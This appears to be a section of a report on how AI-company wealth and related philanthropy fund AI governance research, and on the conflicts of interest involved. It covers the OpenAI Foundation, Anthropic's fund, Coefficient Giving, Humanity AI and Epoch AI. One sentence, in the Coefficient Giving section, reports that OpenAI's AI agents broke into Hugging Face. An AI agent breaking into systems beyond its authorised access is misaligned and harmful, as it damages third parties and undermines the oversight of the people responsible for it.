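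Flexner thought curiosity and practical work were compatible. He praised Louis Pasteur for studying the problems of French brewers and Paul Ehrlich for his determined search for a syphilis drug. Wallsten's list of shared questions could be a good compromise for developing new concepts, but somebody also has to write his yearly assessment of AI safety frameworks, even in years when nobody finds it interesting.

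Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. If each took one person two months to assess properly, the work would occupy two people full-time for a year. The institute could hire staff for this and leave the ten senior scholars free, which would probably cost less than persuading a top theorist to do the assessments every year.

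## AI company wealth and the research it now pays for

By late 2026, AI companies and their founders had set aside or promised hundreds of times the $250 million that Wallsten wanted for his institute. The OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI, and Anthropic planned to commit 5% of its shares to a fund for the public benefit. But nearly all of this wealth was still in the companies' own shares, and the plans for spending it focused much more on disease, jobs and technical safety than on governance. Many researchers who study the companies relied instead on grants from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

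### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said the foundation would receive more if the business reached a certain valuation. The stake is 26% of the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

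Because the foundation owns these shares, it doesn't have to ask OpenAI for more money every few years, the way the Oversight Board has to ask Meta. In that respect it resembles an endowment. But it is a funder, not a research institute, so the researchers it supports still have to ask it for more money when their grants end.

Grantees returning to the OpenAI Foundation for more funding would be asking people who also run the company. In January 2026 all but one of the foundation's board members also sat on OpenAI's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The overlap is probably a little smaller now, because in September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's. Christiano also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all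 model evaluations.

If a testing group funded by the OpenAI Foundation found that OpenAI's newest model helps users plan cyberattacks, it would be in much the same position as the research director awaiting the December budget meeting. The foundation's staff can recommend another grant, but the board decides, and most of its members are also responsible for the company that sells the model. They might well approve the grant, since the foundation has a committee that oversees safety at OpenAI and should want to know about such problems.

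The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its term for helping society cope with AI's risks. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to spend at least $1 billion, or about 0.8% of the stake, on all its programmes over the following year. A private foundation that mainly makes grants would have to pay out 5%, or about $6.5 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and doesn't have to. It would also have struggled to pay out that much, because OpenAI had not yet listed its shares on a stock exchange.

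Only part of the money is for research on AI's risks. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was completing more than $130 million in resilience grants, which cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people and the safety of AI models. He wants independent institutions to evaluate models. But none of the ten latest headlines on the foundation's news page in November 2026 named a recipient of the model safety money, so it is unclear who got it or on what terms.

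The OpenAI Foundation's mandate for model safety leaves out much of AI governance. Its job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, defines model safety as technical work, such as testing models and learning to control them, though it also mentions industry standards. The mandate would cover a study of how to test a chatbot for dangerous knowledge, but probably not one of whether OpenAI should need a licence to build the chatbot.

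According to the same advertisement, the new officer will identify organisations that should exist, find people to build them and steer AI resources to grantees. This could fill gaps, but a funder with close ties to OpenAI would then be choosing who founds the bodies that test OpenAI's models. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI.

The foundation's community grants are some evidence that it can fund critics without restricting their advocacy. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 while it belonged to a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more independent of OpenAI. PICO's director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. In October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million in unrestricted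 grants to 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). However, local nonprofits seldom publish research on whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises.

OpenAI itself has treated critics more harshly. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the same coalition, for internal messages about their organising and funding. It was looking for ties to Musk, which may have been a proper legal purpose. Even so, a small research group might hesitate to criticise a company that could force it to spend money answering a subpoena.

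Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed, prefers the approach California took in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Their charitable wealth went to new foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the insurers'. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring with conditions on oversight, but let the nonprofit's and the company's boards overlap.

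Taylor defends the close tie because the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. The coalition wants the foundation to diversify because its funds would shrink if OpenAI failed. Ford's and Hughes's endowments also began dependent on one company, but the OpenAI Foundation's position is more awkward because it pays for research on the company's own products.

### Grants from OpenAI itself

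OpenAI also gives money directly, and one of its gifts has fairly strong protection against donor influence. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the gift pays for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed and does not influence how the fund selects projects.

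OpenAI supplied about a fifth of a fund worth more than £27 million. If it dislikes one project's results, it can refuse to contribute to the next round, but that would shrink the whole fund, not just that project's funding. Pooling the money therefore protects individual researchers quite well. However, the fund supports technical research in fields such as cryptography and game theory, so it does not show that OpenAI would pay on the same terms for research on how governments should regulate the company.

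In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative and inconclusive findings. That should prevent the company from suppressing an unwelcome result.

Some critics object to small grants even when the terms are good. In late 2025 OpenAI launched another $2 million programme, for research on AI's harms, and some critics called it "grantwashing". They feared that it would give researchers conflicts of interest and leave the largest risks unstudied. The concern about unstudied risks is partly about size, since $2 million is a sixth of what Wallsten's institute would spend in a year. A larger grant would pay for more research, but it would also worsen the conflicts of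 interest.

### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. Its board can then add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. The fund might donate large sums to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers harmed by AI.

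Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company (LLC), so the shares stay under Anthropic's control. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that an LLC has more freedom than a foundation because it has no minimum payout and can disclose less about its spending. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. It promised more details about the fund's governance in the following months.

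None of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, but the effect of this restriction will depend largely on how Anthropic defines lobbying. American tax law generally does not count a charity's comments on an agency's proposed rule as lobbying, yet Bertrand and colleagues found that such comments resembled the donors' own. Under that definition, a research institute could take the fund's money and send regulators comments that suit Anthropic without either of them violating the restriction.

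The extra 2% would make the fund unusually sensitive to Anthropic's success. If the company's value rose from a baseline of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, the fund's stake could grow from $50 billion (5%) to $105 billion (7%). A 50% rise in the company's value could therefore more than double the value of the fund. Scholars who relied on the fund for their income would have a stronger interest in Anthropic's growth than if the fund held a fixed number of shares.

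The fund's estimated value fell by about 30% in three weeks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the 5% stake at about $100 billion on October 26, assuming Anthropic went public at the $2 trillion valuation investors were considering. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put it at about $70 billion on November 16, which implies a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

If Wallsten's institute had received $250 million in Anthropic shares at the October estimate, those shares would have been worth $175 million at the November estimate. A 5% draw would have fallen from $12.5 million a year to $8.75 million, a difference greater than what the institute would pay all fourteen of its scholars. Both valuations are estimates of what the shares might sell for, so the gap partly reflects uncertainty rather than an actual loss. But trustees setting a budget would face the same problem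 either way.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic also matched early employees' donations three to one. The company says that, counting these commitments and the new fund, about 20% of its shares will go to the public good.

These gifts differ greatly in how hard they would be to undo.

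| Gift or promise | Who owns the money or shares | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | The foundation, a charity | Yes, though a board that largely overlaps with OpenAI's controls it |
| The foundation's $25 billion commitment | The foundation, until it makes each grant | Apparently not, and it has no published timetable |
| Anthropic's 5% | An LLC that Anthropic owns | No outside charity has a right to it yet |
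| Anthropic founders' 80% pledges | The founders, until they give the shares away | Unclear |
| Donations that have reached a charity | The charity | Yes |

When someone publicly promises money to unnamed causes, generally no charity has a right to sue for it. The founders may have signed something more binding, but Olson's report describes only pledges. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic's fund reflected "an intention to do things in the future". The company can claim a tax deduction only when it moves shares to a public charity, which is also roughly when it would lose the power to reverse the decision.

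The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but wanted to see what the fund did. Buchanan's view seems fairer so soon after the announcement, although Marcus is right about who controls the shares.

Anthropic has separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects. That is four-fifths of the endowment Wallsten proposed, so cost alone cannot explain why an AI company would decline to endow a governance institute.

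### Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. There seems to be no full count of who pays for AI governance research, but several of the best-known groups rely heavily on Coefficient Giving.

The clearest figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends such as the computing power used to train AI models. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Gifts of stated amounts from all other donors total $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of this money. These figures exclude Epoch AI's income from contracts, which may be substantial.

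Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI and national security, also began with money from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when CSET started in 2019. The first grant was $55 million over five years, and the funder later gave more. That first grant came to $11 million a year, close to the full budget of Wallsten's institute. Few other donors could replace a grant of that size if Coefficient Giving stopped funding CSET.

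Neither group depends on an AI company to renew these grants, but the funder has ties to the industry. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He is married to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. People also move from the funder to the companies' charities. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's work on diseases, came from Coefficient Giving.

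Critics in Washington have argued that the groups Open Philanthropy funds exaggerate catastrophic risks and favour strict rules that only the largest AI companies could afford to follow. The Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good and that shaped Open Philanthropy from the beginning. These are partly objections to the researchers' views, and a funder can choose researchers for their views whether or not it owns AI shares.

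The funder has handled its financial and personal ties through disclosure and some separation. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei, the sister of an OpenAI researcher. Moskovitz reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025 so that he would not profit from them personally. But if the shares eventually pay for grants, the grant budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

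Coefficient Giving has also paid for work that an AI company might find uncomfortable. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Redwood did not need OpenAI's money to stay open, so it could risk displeasing the company. But OpenAI chose the investigators, so a group that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

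The field's dependence on AI wealth will probably grow. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. He presents this as a model's projection, not a commitment. If he is right, a $250 million endowment would take about 0.6% of one year's new giving.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget depends on what the companies are worth. The effect on any one paper is probably small, because few papers move the value of a trillion-dollar company. A crash would be a bigger problem. If half the field's money came from AI shares and they fell by 60%, the field would lose 30% of its income. Researchers could not easily turn to another donor, because the other donors who hold AI shares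 would have lost money too. The companies might also cut their own safety spending that year.

### Humanity AI

Ten foundations set up Humanity AI in October 2025, partly to counter the influence of AI developers. They committed $500 million over five years, according to AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million*. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead the group, which also includes the Ford Foundation. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a shared fund for some of the money.

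This money depends much less on AI companies. Most of the foundations' wealth comes from older fortunes, and the programme has ten members, so it would survive if one left. The programme is still smaller than the AI companies' plans. The OpenAI Foundation expected to spend ten times as much in a year, though both totals include a lot of work that isn't research. Humanity AI's first grantees included AI Now, an institute that studies AI's social effects, and a programme at Howard University's law school to develop AI that advances civil rights.

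The separation from industry is incomplete. The Mozilla Foundation is a member, and Mozilla earns most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Mozilla's browser. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, another member, supported the AI Safety Fund alongside four AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

A more serious concern is that Humanity AI, like Britain's gambling levy, could bias research in the opposite direction from industry money, because its members came together believing that a few companies have too much power over AI. Having both kinds of funder should make the field more balanced, but only if they support research on the same questions. For example, an institute that studies artists' livelihoods will not correct a mistake in a company-funded study of model testing.

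### How Epoch AI handles company money

Epoch AI is a useful example of a research body that takes some money from AI companies and publishes its rules for doing so. It has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as for the British government and the EU's AI Office. Under its policy, Epoch

- looks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish,
- gives priority to projects with public results,
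- tries to charge companies at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that donors do not subsidise them, and
- promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

Epoch's pricing rule is unusual and sensible. A company that gets cheap research from a nonprofit receives a favour, which it could later return or decline to return. Paying the market price avoids this, because the company has only bought a service. But the rule makes company work profitable, and Epoch uses the profits mainly to subsidise its public research. If that income became large, losing a client would hurt that research.

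The promise to disclose matters because Epoch has been late to disclose funding before. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI. Epoch did not reveal this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that OpenAI was paying, or that it had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. Nothing suggests that the money changed the problems, but outsiders had reason to distrust a score from a company that could see most of them in advance.

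Epoch now lists its FrontierMath work for OpenAI, but it does not list what companies paid, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see who Epoch's clients are but not how much it depends on them. Epoch could fix this by publishing the share of its yearly income that comes from each company.

Epoch also avoids some conflicts by not lobbying or recommending policies, although it might estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover. This makes it easier for companies and governments to trust its numbers. A governance institute could not do the same without giving up much of its purpose, which is to judge whether proposed rules are good ideas.

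The policy does not remove every financial tie. Epoch's investment portfolio includes AI and semiconductor shares, and Epoch argues that gains on them will give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. If AI advances very quickly, the shares should rise just as the public needs more information about AI. This is a reasonable hedge for a body that measures trends. It would suit Wallsten's institute much less, because its scholars would recommend rules that could lower the value of those shares.

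### The means of influence that remain

| Means of influence | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Coefficient Giving | Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal of money | Grantees have to ask the foundation again | Anthropic controls every gift | Grantees have to ask again, often with few alternatives | Ten foundations decide what happens after five years |
| Appointments | Most board members have also sat on OpenAI's board | Anthropic controls the LLC | No AI company appoints its leaders | Each foundation has its own board |
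| Mandate | Technical safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people, among other causes | Mostly undecided, with no lobbying or political gifts | Broad, with a strong interest in catastrophic risks | Five areas, chosen to put people's interests first |
| Choice of researchers and questions | Staff recommend grants and the board decides | Not yet announced | The funder and its staff | Each foundation, and a shared fund |
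| Access to data | OpenAI holds the records | Anthropic holds the records | AI companies hold the records | AI companies hold the records |
| Value of the asset given | Mostly OpenAI shares | Anthropic shares | Mostly a Facebook fortune, with AI wealth expected to add more | Ten separate foundations' investments |

Epoch's contracts are harder to fit into the table because each client can choose not to return. Epoch's policy protects its choice of questions and its findings, and its dependence on Coefficient Giving for donations makes any one company less important. It also gets data from some clients, which still requires their consent.

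### No endowment yet

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have made an irrevocable endowment to an independent governance research body. Meta's trust is irrevocable, but it supports a body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. The OpenAI Foundation is as wealthy as an endowment but lacks a separate board. An independent administrator manages OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, but the funding is not permanent.

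An independent trust could be smaller than the companies' present funds. At November's estimate, Anthropic could give one $250 million in shares using about 0.36% of the 5% it has promised. The OpenAI Foundation could give the same amount using about 0.2% of its stake.
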